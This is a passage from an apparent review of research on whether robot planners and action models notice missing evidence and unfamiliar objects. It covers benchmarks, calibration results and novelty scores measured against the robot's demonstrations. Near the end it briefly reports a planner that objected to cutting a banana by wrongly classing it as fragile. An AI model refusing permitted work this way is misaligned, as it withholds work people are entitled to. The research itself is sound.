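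A high score may not reflect good judgement, though. For the questions about outcomes, the right answer was always "indeterminate", so a model that usually chose that option would do well without using the video. GPT-5.2 may simply be more cautious than GPT-6 Sol. To tell caution from judgement, researchers need matched cases in which the same kind of question sometimes has a definite answer.

### Signals that exist inside a model but not in its answer

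*TRAPSBench* (Pramono, Cai and Kulkarni, 2026) uses a physics simulator to create such cases. Each of its 1,404 pairs includes one version in which the model can work out the answer and one in which it can't. In some pairs, a wall hides the place where objects collide. In others, the video of a chaotic process, such as tumbling dice, stops before the result is clear. In half of the pairs, the video stays the same but the question changes to one that can't be answered, such as a question about a ball of a colour that doesn't appear.

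The researchers scored each model with

$$\text{Score} = \text{Acc} \times \max(0,\ \text{AbsRec} - \text{FalseAbs}),$$

where Acc is accuracy on the answerable versions, AbsRec is the share of unanswerable versions on which the model declines, and FalseAbs is the share of answerable ones on which it declines. A model that always declines scores zero, and so does one that never does.

None of the 16 models scored above 0.292 with an ordinary prompt. Most declined to answer far more often with a second, "guided" prompt, which included an instruction to reply "I don't know" when the evidence was insufficient.

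| Model | Correct when answerable | Declined when unanswerable, ordinary prompt | Declined when unanswerable, guided prompt | Declined when answerable, guided prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63% | 49% | 78% | 4.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 72% | 30% | 83% | 4.2% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 70% | 10% | 57% | 1.4% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 65% | 3% | 34% | 0.9% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 54% | 28% | 39% | 8.9% |
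| Gemma 4 E4B | 47% | 43% | 76% | 25.6% |

The first column of percentages comes from the ordinary prompt, and the guided prompt barely changed those figures for most models. Gemini 3.1 Pro therefore became much more careful with little downside. Gemma 4 E4B, a small open model, also became more cautious, but it declined about a quarter of the questions it could have answered.

Even these averages overstate how well the models notice missing visual evidence. The typical model declined about four times as often when the question was faulty as when the visual evidence was missing. GPT-5 Pro, for instance, declined 23.8% of the faulty questions about chaotic scenes but only 0.4% of the sound questions about videos that ended too soon. The wording of a question about a ball that doesn't exist gives a clue to the problem, while "put the pan on the tray" is a sensible instruction whether the pan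 is hot or cold.

To test whether the models internally represented that evidence was missing, Pramono and colleagues recorded activations from every layer of Qwen3-VL-8B. They trained a linear classifier to separate answerable from unanswerable cases in one set of videos and questions, then tested it on another. When trained on hidden collisions and tested on faulty questions about chaotic scenes, the classifier reached an AUROC of 0.91 at its best layer. Some other combinations scored much lower, one at 0.57, and all these scores are inflated because the best layer was chosen after the fact.

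To test whether the classifier was only detecting cases where the model was about to decline, the researchers kept only the unanswerable cases that the model had confidently answered. The results hardly changed, so the activations separated answerable from unanswerable cases even when the written answer contained no sign of doubt. The finding also held in two open models from other developers, Gemma 4 E4B and LLaVA-NeXT-Video-7B.

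Pramono and colleagues then steered Qwen3-VL-8B, much as in the experiments with familiar names, by adding a direction that pointed from answerable to unanswerable cases. Under the guided prompt, adding the direction raised the share of answerable questions the model declined from 11% to 54%. Subtracting it lowered the share of unanswerable questions the model declined from 67% to 32%. Under the ordinary prompt, adding the direction raised the share of answerable questions declined only from 0% to 1%.

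The researchers conclude that the guided prompt lets a signal already present in the model influence its answer. The Qwen3-VL-8B results fit that well, but the effect was only partial in Gemma and absent in LLaVA, where steering worked under both prompts. The paper's title says that vision-language models "encode but fail to express" restraint, but the internal evidence comes from three small open models, and nobody outside OpenAI and Google can run the same test on GPT-5 or Gemini.

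These results add to the evidence that a model can answer too readily for reasons other than familiarity. The videos show simulated balls, walls and dice, not household objects that appear in millions of photographs, yet the models seldom declined to answer. A strong tendency to answer is enough to explain this, and making the objects less familiar would not fix it.

The hot pan may also be harder than most of these cases. In Qwen3-VL-8B, directions computed from hidden collisions induced refusals on 75% of answerable questions from a different domain, while directions from the chaotic scenes reached only 15%. Pramono and colleagues suggest that a wall makes it obvious that something is missing, while a video that stops early looks complete. A picture of a hot pan also looks complete, and nobody has checked whether a model carries any internal signal for a missing temperature.

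### What prompts, reasoning and training change

The guided prompt's success suggests an easy way to improve planners: tell them to decline when the evidence is insufficient. In a system such as KnowNo, that could mean adding "find out whether the pan is hot" to the list of possible next steps. But the instruction in *TRAPSBench* came with a single question about a single event. Almost every household action involves some property that a camera can't confirm, so a planner making hundreds of decisions would have to apply the instruction only to the few properties that matter each time.

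Longer reasoning did not help consistently. Reasoning raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's rate of declining by 4 to 13 percentage points, depending on the kind of case. The reasoning version of a larger Qwen3-VL model did worse than the ordinary version, declining 71.7% of faulty questions about chaotic scenes, while the ordinary version declined 82.3%. In 24% of the wrong answers the researchers examined, the model's written reasoning included doubt but the model answered anyway, like the 2023 robot planner that fetched the hoodie.

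Pramono and colleagues did not try further training, but Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) did, on a related problem, in *Seeing Isn't Knowing*. They generated indoor scenes and asked spatial questions, such as which of two objects is closer, while furniture hid more and more of one object. When less than 5% of that object remained visible, the correct answer to most questions was "cannot determine".

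GPT-5.4 gave that response to 21.1% of the unanswerable questions, and GPT-5-mini to 8.4%. GPT-4o, the oldest OpenAI model in the test, reached 63.6%, partly because it was generally cautious. It answered only 43.7% of the answerable questions correctly, the lowest share of all eight models.

A structured prompt that made the model check what was visible had a similar drawback. It raised GPT-5-mini's score on unanswerable questions from 8.4% to 30.4% but lowered its accuracy on answerable ones from 66.2% to 54.7%. This trade-off is worse than the guided prompt's in *TRAPSBench*, which suggests that the benefit depends heavily on the task and the wording.

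Zhang and colleagues got better results by fine-tuning Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small model from early 2025, on scenes with hidden or misleading evidence. The model improved on both answerable and unanswerable questions about hidden objects. In another part of the test, the camera was so close to one of two objects that the smaller one could look larger. Before training, the model followed the misleading appearance in 65.6% of these cases. After training, it almost never did, but it declined to answer in 86.2% of cases and judged the sizes correctly in only 13.8%.

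A robot would often be right to decline when the evidence is misleading. The result shows that developers can teach a model to stop in specific visual situations, but the training relied on scenes whose faults the researchers could generate and label automatically. Teaching the same lesson about heat would require pictures of pans labeled with their measured temperatures. Where hot and cold pans look alike, this training could only teach the model to ask about pans in general.

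### Choosing to look again or to measure

A useful robot must do more than decline, because someone or something must then supply the missing fact. Zhang and colleagues tested whether models could choose a better view. When they showed GPT-5.4 five views and asked which would best settle a question about size, it chose correctly 70.9% of the time. When it first had to decide whether its current view was good enough, its score fell to 28.5%, and it usually failed to recognize that it needed a better view.

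Saha, Roy Dipta and colleagues (2026), in *New Evidence, Same Choice*, studied the same decision with physical measurements. A model had to predict, for example, whether a block would slide past a mark after a push of known strength. The distance is

$$d = \frac{J^2}{2\mu g m^2},$$

where $J$ is the strength of the push (its impulse), $\mu$ is the friction and $m$ is the mass. The prompt gave two possible values for the mass and two for the friction. An image showed the result of one earlier measurement, and the model could either stop and answer or pay for another.

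With a push of 2 newton-seconds, the distances in this invented example are as follows.

| | Mass 1 kg | Mass 2 kg |
|---|---|---|
| Friction 0.1 | 2.04 m | 0.51 m |
| Friction 0.3 | 0.68 m | 0.17 m |

Suppose the mark is at 1 metre and the same question is asked with two different images. If the image shows that the friction is 0.3, the block stops before the mark whatever its mass, so the model should answer at once. If the image shows that the friction is 0.1, the answer depends on the mass, so the model should measure the mass before answering.

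When six open models answered directly, they made the same choice for both halves of 95.1% to 100% of the 288 image pairs, although the right choice always changed. They got both halves right in at most 0.3% of pairs. When the models first gave a sentence or two of reasoning, the best one, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, got both right in 5.9%.

The errors differed from model to model. Pixtral, with 12 billion parameters, stopped and answered in 97.6% of cases. Stopping was right half the time, so always stopping would score 50%, and an ordinary accuracy score could hide the failure. Qwen2.5-VL-3B did ask for more measurements, but when it requested a test of a single property on a question that was still open, 83.5% of the time it chose the property it had already measured.

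The models also failed the control tasks, which makes the cause of their other failures hard to identify. Saha and colleagues had planned to require 75% accuracy from Qwen2.5-VL-7B when it received every physical value as a number, but none of the six models reached that level. Most also could not reliably recover the measured property from the image. A model that can't do the calculation can't tell whether another measurement would affect the result, so the results don't show a separate inability to recognise missing evidence.

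All six models are small or medium-sized systems from 2024 and 2025, far behind those that now run robot planners, and current models may well handle the arithmetic. But better arithmetic would not remove the decision described in the test. A robot with a thermometer in its gripper has to decide to use it on the pan and not on every spoon before it knows which of them is hot.

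## Novelty measured against web data and against the robot's own demonstrations

A robot with a thermometer could use it only on objects that are new to it, and ask a person about those same objects. To do this, it needs a measure of novelty, and every such measure compares the present input with some reference data. For a robot that runs on foundation models, the two obvious choices are the web data used to train the pretrained model and the demonstrations used to train its action model.

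An input's novelty relative to web data can differ completely from its novelty relative to the robot's own demonstrations. Let $u(x; D)$ be the novelty of an input $x$ relative to reference data $D$. If a robot's demonstrations contain mugs and bowls but no stemware, a wine glass has a low $u(x; D_{\text{web}})$ and a high $u(x; D_{\text{demo}})$. Both values are correct, but a problem arises when a designer wants $u(x; D_{\text{demo}})$ and the robot's software computes something closer to $u(x; D_{\text{web}})$.

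Measuring novelty against the robot's demonstrations is also more practical. Web data is too large to inspect, but developers who collect their own robot recordings can check whether a wine glass appears in them.

### What robotics papers mean by an unseen object

Robotics papers usually call an object new if it is missing from the robot's demonstrations. Chen and colleagues point out that the pretrained model's training data may have included the same object many times, and that current evaluations don't control for this. Suppose a robot picks up a pineapple that appears in none of its demonstrations. We can't tell from the success rate whether the robot learned from practice how to grip large, rough objects, whether the pretrained model recognised the pineapple from photographs and supplied something useful about its size and shape, or both.

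Chen and colleagues raise this confound against claims of success, but it applies equally to uncertainty. An action model's confidence about the pineapple may come from practice with similar objects, which would partly justify it, or from photographs, which might not. If the model is uncertain, the cause may just be the pineapple's awkward shape. A test has to vary web exposure and robot practice separately to tell these explanations apart.

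Benchmarks also tend to give robots only valid, feasible instructions. A pretrained model may be able to recognise an impossible or unsafe task, but these benchmarks can't show whether it still can after being trained to produce robot actions.

### Performance on objects missing from the demonstrations

Web exposure doesn't make unseen objects easy to handle. *REALM* (Sedlacek, Yefanov and colleagues, 2025) tested the action models π0, π0-FAST (a variant of π0) and NVIDIA's GR00T N1.5 in simulation. All three build on vision-language models pretrained on web data and were trained further on DROID, a large collection of robot recordings. The researchers varied ten tasks in 15 ways, such as changing the lighting or the object's mass, and ran 25 attempts for each combination of model, task and change. They scored each attempt by the share of stages the robot completed, such as reaching, grasping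 and lifting.

Replacing the target with an unseen object affected the scores more than any of the other 14 changes. Asking for a different object that was already in the scene and well represented in the DROID demonstrations had the seventh-largest effect. Both changes require a new instruction and a new movement, so the difference between their effects suggests that the demonstrations matter a good deal. The simulator seems to be a fair substitute for real robots, because the results correlated strongly across nearly 800 pairs of real and simulated attempts.

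A random change in the object's mass, which is a hidden physical state, ranked only eleventh. This gives little reassurance about hidden states, because the scoring counts whether the robot grasped and lifted the object, so lifting a wine glass it had just cracked could still count as a success.

*REALM* can't separate the two kinds of familiarity, because its unseen objects differ in name, appearance and shape all at once, and it does not compare objects that are common on the web with objects that are rare there. Some of the "unseen" objects may also appear in the robot recordings from π0's maker, which the model was trained on before DROID. Sedlacek and colleagues suspect that training on DROID damaged what the pretrained models had learned, which would also help explain failures on objects that the web covers well. Models can also fail when familiar objects appear in new combinations.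 *AC-VLA* (2026) reports that π0.5, a successor to π0, succeeded with a real arm on 93.7% of trained tasks but on only 35% of new pairings of the same objects and places.

### Whether confidence falls when action models fail

An action model that often fails on unseen objects could still be safe if its confidence dropped first. *REALM* did not measure confidence. Zollo and Zemel (2025), in *Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language-Action Models*, did, for four action models that write each movement as a series of tokens, much as a language model writes words. For a movement with $D$ dimensions, such as the position of the arm and the opening of the gripper, they averaged the probabilities of the chosen tokens:

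$$c = \frac{1}{D}\sum_{d=1}^{D} \max_k p_{d,k},$$

where $p_{d,k}$ is the probability of option $k$ in dimension $d$. They took this number before the robot moved and compared it with whether the attempt succeeded, over 500 attempts per set of tasks in LIBERO, a simulated benchmark of household manipulation.

The worst result came from OpenVLA, an open action model, on LIBERO-10, a set of ten longer tasks. It succeeded in 53.2% of attempts. When attempts were grouped by confidence, the average gap between confidence and success rate was 0.381. If the model was overconfident in every group, its average confidence was about 0.91. On an easier set, it succeeded in 88.0% of attempts and the gap was 0.060.

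Action models aren't always overconfident. UniVLA succeeded in 97.2% of attempts on one set, with a gap of 0.162 between its confidence and its success rate. Because confidence can't exceed 1, overconfidence can explain at most 0.028 of that gap, so most of it came from underconfidence.

This kind of confidence applies to the next movement, which limits its use as a warning. Zollo and Zemel found that in OpenVLA it was most informative around the middle of a task and less so towards the end. A robot that has already knocked over a bottle may still have high confidence in its next arm movement. In one attempt to put a wine bottle on a rack, confidence fell sharply before the gripper reached the bottle, and the robot then knocked it down. A rule that stopped the robot at low confidence would have prevented that accident, but in another attempt the same rule would have interrupted a successful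 grasp. These are selected examples, and the models had trained on these tasks. The paper leaves unfamiliar settings to future work, so it doesn't show whether confidence stays high on an object the robot has never handled.

Even on trained tasks, a model's confidence may not distinguish failed attempts from successful ones. *CalVLA* (Godwin, 2026) measured how often OpenVLA had lower confidence in a failed attempt than in a successful one. The AUROC was 0.45, slightly worse than guessing. Godwin then trained the model on pairs of moments from successful and failed attempts at the same task, penalizing it unless its confidence was higher in the successful attempt by a set margin. The same confidence measure then reached an AUROC of 0.73 on 100 held-out starting positions.

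The success rate fell from 58% to 55% after the training, but three training runs are too few to establish the cause. A simple classifier that used the model's activations without changing its movements reached 0.64, and the difference between the two methods was inconclusive. Both methods need recorded failures, which for wine glasses means breaking some or simulating the breakage accurately enough for the training to work on real glasses.

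Measuring how a model responds to small image changes gives no better warning of failure. Mahato and Ren (2026), in *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift*, covered part of OpenVLA's camera image with a black rectangle, which cut its success rate from 57% to 17%. They then jittered the image slightly at each step and measured how much the model's movements varied. Within failed attempts, this variation was no higher just before the failure than earlier (an AUROC of 0.496). A classifier trained on the model's activations did far better, at 0.972, but Mahato and Ren trained and tested it on the same tasks and starting positions. Its AUROC fell to 0.689 on a different kind of image change, and it raised more than three warnings per attempt on ordinary images.

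This evidence shows that the probabilities an action model assigns to its own movements are a poor guide to failure, even in conditions close to its training, so a robot's designer needs a different signal. It does not show that web familiarity keeps action models confident.

### Comparing the backbone's uncertainty with distance from the demonstrations

*Post-hoc Epistemic Uncertainty for Vision–Language–Action Policies* (Keller, Bloße and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to comparing the two kinds of reference data directly. The study used SmolVLA, a small action model. Its backbone, a pretrained vision-language model, processes the camera images, the instruction and the state of the robot's joints. A second network, the action expert, uses the backbone's output to produce the next 50 movements by refining random noise in ten steps.

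The researchers trained SmolVLA on 1,437 demonstrations and tested it on the ten tasks of LIBERO-10. The demonstrations covered three of those tasks. The model succeeded in 70–88% of attempts on those three and almost always failed on the other seven. They then added demonstrations chosen at random, in ten rounds of five requests, and tested the model again. They repeated the procedure with three training runs.

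At each stage they computed several uncertainty scores from the robot's first view of the scene, before it moved. For each score, they ranked the ten tasks by average uncertainty and by success rate, then calculated the correlation between the two rankings. They chose the sign so that 1 means a more uncertain task always had a lower success rate. A value of 0 means the score gives no information about which tasks will fail.

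| Score | Average of the two tests | Seven tasks without demonstrations | After ten rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backbone's token entropy | −0.09 | −0.21 | 0.03 |
| Backbone's perplexity | −0.14 | −0.19 | −0.08 |
| Spread of sampled movements | 0.43 | 0.72 | 0.15 |
| Disagreement between two action models | 0.75 | 0.83 | 0.66 |
| Distance from the demonstrations | 0.77 | 0.84 | 0.69 |
| Number of demonstrations of the task | 0.82 | 0.94 | about 0.70 |

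Token entropy and perplexity both rise when the backbone's next-token predictions become less certain. Neither helped identify the tasks the robot couldn't do. Their negative signs mean little because the results varied so much between training runs. Distance from the demonstrations worked well, and simply counting the demonstrations worked at least as well as any learned score. The count is useful only for comparison, because a robot in a new kitchen has no list of task labels to look up.

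Ranking these tasks was an easy test, because at the first stage a score could do well just by separating three trained tasks from seven untrained ones. Even so, the backbone's uncertainty failed it. This score, which came from the web-trained part of the robot, didn't respond to missing robot experience, while a score that used the demonstrations as reference data did.

That result may not apply to planners, however. SmolVLA moves through its action expert and doesn't need to write text, so its backbone's token probabilities may mean very little. Planners do write text, so their option probabilities could behave differently. A correlation near zero also shows only that the backbone's uncertainty was uninformative. Keller and colleagues did not test the argument's more specific prediction that uncertainty stays low because the objects are familiar.

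In the simulation, the researchers trained a stronger "supervisor" model on demonstrations of all the tasks, as a stand-in for a person the robot could ask. They then gave the supervisor the starting positions with the highest uncertainty and left the rest to the robot. When they ranked the positions by distance from the demonstrations, the robot could keep 26% of them while the combined success rate stayed within two percentage points of the supervisor's own. When they ranked them by the backbone's entropy, the robot could keep only 5%.

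The same distance score can help identify which demonstrations the robot still needs. When the score was used to select which demonstrations to request, SmolVLA's success rate reached 65.7% after 75 requests, compared with 54.7% when the requests were random.

### Evidence that action models do register missing practice

One row of the table is evidence against a simple version of the argument. SmolVLA starts from random noise, so it can produce different movements for the same scene, and the spread of these movements is a measure of its uncertainty. Before the extra demonstrations, the spread was wider on tasks it hadn't practised, and the correlation between a wider spread and fewer demonstrations was 0.64. So although SmolVLA has a web-trained backbone, its uncertainty partly reflected which tasks it hadn't practised.

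After ten rounds, when every task had some demonstrations, the correlation dropped to 0.21. Keller and colleagues regard the earlier correlation as indirect, because spread mainly reflects how many ways of doing a task are plausible under the model, and that number happened to be larger where the model had to extrapolate. Spread may therefore be a useful signal when a robot has never done anything like the task, but a weak one when it has done the task a few times, as with a household robot that has lifted three wine glasses.

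Disagreement between two separately trained action models held up better, and its correlation with the demonstration count was still 0.82 after the ten rounds. The measure comes from *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies* (Römer et al., 2026), which compares how two models would refine the same noisy movement. Disagreement also depends on reference data, though less directly, because two models agree where their shared training data determines the answer. For planners that data is largely web text, so two planners can agree on moving a hot pan. An action model learns its movements mostly from the demonstrations, so disagreement appears where demonstrations are scarce.

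This suggests that the argument applies less well to action models than to planners. But the planner is usually the component that decides whether to ask for help, so a wide spread in the action model's movements helps only if the system passes that information to the planner. Running a second action model also takes a lot of computing time. In the experiments, scoring 500 starting positions took 38.8 minutes with two models, compared with 0.8 minutes for distance from the demonstrations.

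### How the distance score works

SmolVLA turns each observation into a long list of numbers, an embedding, in which similar scenes should have similar values. Keller and colleagues stored an embedding of the first view in every demonstration, rescaled so that no single dimension dominated. To score a new scene, they compute its similarity to every stored embedding and collect the results in a list, $\mathbf{k}$. The score is

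$$u = 1 - \mathbf{k}^{\top}(K + \lambda I)^{-1}\mathbf{k}.$$

This is the variance of a Gaussian process, a statistical model that is certain near the points it has observed and uncertain far from them. In the formula, $K$ is a table of the similarities among the stored embeddings, $I$ is the identity matrix, and $\lambda$ is a small constant. With a single stored example, the list $\mathbf{k}$ becomes one number, $k$. The table $K$ becomes 1, because an embedding's similarity to itself is 1, and the formula reduces to

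$$u = 1 - \frac{k^2}{1+\lambda}, \qquad k = \exp\!\left(-\frac{d^2}{2\ell^2}\right).$$

Here $d$ is the distance between the new scene and the stored one, and $\ell$ sets how quickly similarity decreases with distance. With $\lambda = 0.001$, the score behaves as follows.

| Distance from the stored example | Score |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.001 |
| 0.5ℓ | 0.22 |
| ℓ | 0.63 |
| 3ℓ | 0.9999 |

Repeating a demonstration barely changes these values. With $n$ identical stored examples, the score is $1 - k^2 n/(n+\lambda)$. At a distance of $0.5\ell$, it is 0.222 for one example and 0.221 for a hundred. Recording one mug a hundred times therefore makes a differently shaped mug look barely more familiar than recording it once, which is sensible for a novelty signal.

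The formula measures only whether the demonstrations cover a scene. It doesn't use the outcomes of the robot's attempts, so a scene can have a low score even if the robot fails there every time.

*VLAConf* (Huang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) also measures familiarity against demonstrations, but does so by estimating how often a state occurs in them. It gives every moment in the successful demonstrations a random list of +1s and −1s, and trains a small network to predict the list from the action model's internal state. If a state occurs only once, the network can learn its list exactly. If it occurs $n$ times, each time with a different random list, the best prediction is the average of those lists, in which the positive and negative entries partly cancel. The average squared size of an entry is then $1/n$, so larger outputs indicate states that are rarer in the demonstrations.

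With π0.5, this score separated failed attempts from successful ones with an AUROC of 0.876, compared with 0.731 for a classifier trained directly on successes and failures. The score was measured during attempts, when the gripper may already have visibly missed, so the result doesn't show how well the method would predict failure before the robot touched a glass. Huang and colleagues had to fit a correction to labelled outcomes to turn the score into a probability of success, and they fitted a new one for each set of altered conditions. A robot new to a kitchen would not yet have the labelled outcomes needed to fit a correction there.

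### When the robot's own experience makes a hazard look routine

Distance from the demonstrations does not distinguish the hot pan from a cold one. Suppose the demonstrations include a cold pan on a stove, and the robot now faces the same pan, in the same place, at 200°C. The images, instruction and joint positions are identical, so the embedding is too. The distance is 0 and the score is 0.001, the lowest this formula gives with one stored example, so the hot pan counts as familiar.

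Adding demonstrations with hot pans wouldn't change that, because they would have the same embedding. Similarly, if the robot has often moved clear bottles of water, the unlabelled bottle of drain cleaner will be close to many stored examples. Changing the reference data corrects the confusion between seeing an object and handling it, but a score computed from the observation alone can't reflect anything the observation leaves out.

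The wine glass is a better case for the method because, if the robot has never handled stemware, the glass should be far from every stored example and the robot should ask. But the distance depends on what the embedding represents, and objects that look alike may need different handling. A developer might well collect demonstrations with plastic wine glasses because they survive being dropped. A real glass could then be at a distance of $0.5\ell$ and score 0.22, even though it needs a much gentler grip.

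A second experiment by Keller and colleagues gives some indication of what SmolVLA's embeddings pick up. Using models trained on all ten tasks, they altered the starting conditions and checked whether the score rose. They tried one version of the score that uses the backbone's final embedding and another that uses the action expert's.

| Change | AUROC, backbone embedding | AUROC, action expert embedding |
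|---|---|---|
| Synonyms for all object names | 0.93 | 0.99 |
| Typing error in a word that names no object | 0.86 | 0.97 |
| Another object moved next to the target | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| Most of the target hidden in one camera view | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Target turned by 90° | 0.63 | 0.66 |

The scores were much more sensitive to wording than to the physical scene. This makes them poorly suited to judging safety, since a typing error doesn't change the task but a turned handle may require a different grip. The backbone version averages over each entire camera image, so a change to one small object may have little effect on the score. None of the changes replaced the target with a different object, the change that matters most for the wine glass.

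The synonyms come close to the situation the argument describes, because web text presumably contains these ordinary words many times over, but the demonstrations didn't use them. The robot's success rate fell from 79% with the original instructions to 27% with the synonyms, among the largest drops in the test. Exposure to the words in web data evidently wasn't enough for the action model to use them. Yet the distance score rose in nearly every case, and so did disagreement between two models. A novelty signal can therefore detect something that is common on the web but missing from the robot's own experience, if it uses the right reference data.

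Unfamiliar inputs are not always dangerous, however. Some changes that the action expert's score detected almost perfectly lowered the success rate by less than 20 percentage points, while others caused complete failure. Mahato and Ren likewise note that an unusual observation may be harmless and a familiar one may come just before a failure. Within a single unaltered task, where starting positions differ only slightly, the best distance score predicted failure with an AUROC of only 0.61.

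Scale is another obstacle, because the computation grows with the cube of the number of stored observations, and Keller and colleagues stored at most about 10,000. The 10,000 hours of recordings behind π0, sampled once per second, would give 36 million observations. That is 3,600 times as many, so the exact calculation would take roughly 47 billion times as long. The researchers suggest approximations but haven't tested them. Their results also come from simulation, with one small action model and ten target tasks.

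### An experiment that would separate the two kinds of familiarity

Keller and colleagues varied how many demonstrations a task had, but not how common its objects were on the web. They also compared whole tasks rather than individual objects. LIBERO's sets share some objects, such as a tin of alphabet soup, so a task without demonstrations may involve objects that the robot has handled in other tasks. To test whether web familiarity hides missing practice, an experiment would need objects that are common on the web and objects that are rare there, and the robot would need to have handled only some of each.

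One version might use 40 kitchen objects, half of them common, such as jugs and ladles, and half obscure tools or objects made for the experiment. The researchers would match the two groups for size, weight and strength, because otherwise a difference in confidence might only mean that the rare objects were harder to grip. They would then pick half of each group at random and record the same number of demonstrations for each object picked. All objects would be at room temperature and all containers empty, so that hidden heat or contents couldn't affect the comparison.

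Measuring how common an object is on the web is harder, because developers rarely publish their pretraining data. Researchers could use a model with open training data and count the captions that mention each object. It would be better to train a small backbone on data that excludes all pictures and text about randomly chosen objects. That would be expensive, but it would let researchers control web exposure as tightly as they control robot practice.

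For each object, they would record the robot's confidence before contact and then let it attempt the task. The success rate matters as much as the confidence, because high confidence is a fault only when it isn't justified. These invented results show the pattern the argument predicts.

| Object | Confidence | Success rate | Excess confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common on the web, handled | 0.92 | 0.85 | 0.07 |
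| Common on the web, never handled | 0.90 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Rare on the web, handled | 0.90 | 0.84 | 0.06 |
| Rare on the web, never handled | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.20 |

For objects the robot has never handled, its confidence exceeds its success rate by 0.45 when the objects are common and by 0.20 when they are rare, so web familiarity has raised confidence by 0.25 more than it has raised success. If confidence were 0.90 for both groups, the robot would be overconfident about everything it hadn't practised, and familiarity would not be the cause. If confidence were 0.60 for both, the robot would be responding to its lack of practice, however common the object was.

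The researchers should run the comparison separately for the planner's option probabilities, the action model's confidence and the distance from the demonstrations. Existing evidence gives some reason to expect the results to differ. Distance from the demonstrations will probably depend mainly on whether the robot has handled the object, while the planner's probabilities could depend mostly on web data.

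The argument also depends on the success rates. Suppose the robot succeeded with 85% of the common objects it had never handled, but only 40% of the rare ones. Its confidence of 0.90 on the common objects would then be nearly right, because its web training would have made up for the missing practice.

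## The case that web knowledge makes up for missing experience

A robot that has never touched drain cleaner may still have learned from the web that the liquid burns skin and that the bottle should be kept upright and away from food. Most people have never burned themselves with drain cleaner either, and they handle it safely because they read the label or heard a warning.

This is the most serious objection to the argument, because it can accept that familiarity lowers the robot's uncertainty score. The training that makes a bottle familiar also teaches the model what the bottle can do, so the robot may act safely without asking anyone. The chance of harm in a task is a product of three factors:

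$$P(\text{harm}) = P(\text{hazard}) \times P(\text{no stop} \mid \text{hazard}) \times P(\text{unsafe action} \mid \text{hazard, no stop}).$$

Web knowledge can reduce harm by making a robot less likely to act unsafely around a hazard, even if its novelty signal remains useless. Suppose one task in 100 involves a hazard and the robot never stops. If it acts unsafely in half of those cases, it causes harm in one task out of 200. If web knowledge reduces that to one in 20 cases, the robot causes harm in one task out of 2,000.

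### How well models recognise everyday dangers

Roboticists call this kind of knowledge semantic safety. In *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety*, Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues (2025) use the term for common-sense constraints that are too numerous to list, such as carrying a wine glass upright or keeping a soft toy off a hot stove. For one part of their benchmark, ASIMOV, they used Gemini 1.5 Pro to turn injury reports from US hospital emergency departments into short scenes with possible actions. One report describes a 19-year-old who grabbed a hot flat iron. The tested model had to classify each action as undesirable or not, with human judgements as the correct answers.

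Gemini 1.5 Pro agreed with people on 89.7% of these scenes, and GPT-4 Turbo on 90.6%. Guessing would give about 50%. Gemini scored 83.6% on the whole benchmark, which also includes pictures and ethical dilemmas. Both are old models that had never handled a flat iron, so the objection has strong initial support.

Written rules raised the scores further. With one generated set of rules in its prompt, Gemini reached 94.7% on the injury scenes. But a rule in another generated set tells the robot to seek expert advice about "unfamiliar substances or procedures", and a planner that treats a clear plastic bottle as familiar has no reason to apply it. A rule about *unlabelled* substances would instead depend on something the camera can see. The model can also misapply rules. In a live test, it objected to cutting a banana because it classed the banana as a fragile item.

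In *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?*, Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues (2025) introduced ASIMOV-2.0, a harder successor to the ASIMOV benchmark. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1 averaged 92.3% accuracy at picking the most likely injury in a written scene. They did worse at judging how a proposed action would change the risk, and worse still at recognising risks in video.

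In another part of ASIMOV-2.0, models received a picture and a list of a robot's physical limits, and had to point to objects the robot could safely handle. The limits covered weight, gripper shape, fragility, corrosive labels and heat, which the models had to judge from signs such as steam. Depending on the model, 38.6% to 75% of responses violated a limit. The researchers then trained a robot-reasoning model on only 200 such examples, and it violated fewer limits than any of the major models, so some of these failures are easy to fix.

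The newest results come from *EmbodiSafety* (Cui, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), which tested models on decisions drawn from generated videos of robots in homes, workplaces and public places. Of these decisions, 1,092 were based on single images and 540 on sequences of images. For each, the model had to choose between going ahead, going ahead with safeguards, refusing, and asking for missing information. In the sequences, it could also recover from a failure or hand over to a person. An answer counted only if the model chose the right response, identified the danger and proposed a workable next step.

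| Source | What the model had to do | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Sermanet and colleagues | Judge whether an action in a written scene is undesirable | About 90% correct |
| Jindal and colleagues | Pick the most likely injury in a written scene | 92.3% correct on average for three large models |
| Jindal and colleagues | Judge how an action changes the risk | 74% correct for the top models |
| Jindal and colleagues | Point only to objects within the robot's limits | Limits violated in 38.6% of cases by the best model |
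| Cui and colleagues | Choose a response, identify the danger and say what to do | 56.1% correct on images and 61.5% on sequences for the best model |

The best model in the last row was Claude Opus 5.5, with GPT-6 Astra close behind on images. The decline down the table is only suggestive, because the rows come from different models and tests of different difficulty. The breakdown within *EmbodiSafety* is better evidence. On single images, Claude Opus 5.5 chose the right response in 72.6% of cases, and in 69.6% it also identified the danger correctly. Requiring a workable next step as well cut the score to 56.1%. When the model chose the right response, it nearly always identified the danger too, but it failed much more often to give a workable next step.

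Both of the newer picture tests also exclude the cases that matter most to the argument, in which the danger is not visible. Jindal and colleagues kept a picture only if at least 80% of human raters agreed that it contained an object the robot had to avoid. Cui and colleagues removed examples whose images did not support the expected answer. These filters make the tests fairer, but a picture of a hot pan would fail both if the pan looked the same at 20°C and 200°C. The scores therefore measure knowledge of dangers that people can recognise from the picture.

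Hansen and Xu report that Gemini Robotics ER 2, a current robot planner, outperforms its predecessor and other frontier models at following safety instructions and detecting nearby people. It stopped a humanoid robot when a person was close and resumed work once the area was clear. Parada says the ASIMOV-Agentic benchmark tests whether the planner refuses unsafe tool calls. But in the model card, Google DeepMind forbids users from relying on the model for safety-critical work.

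### Monitors that use web knowledge to judge which anomalies matter

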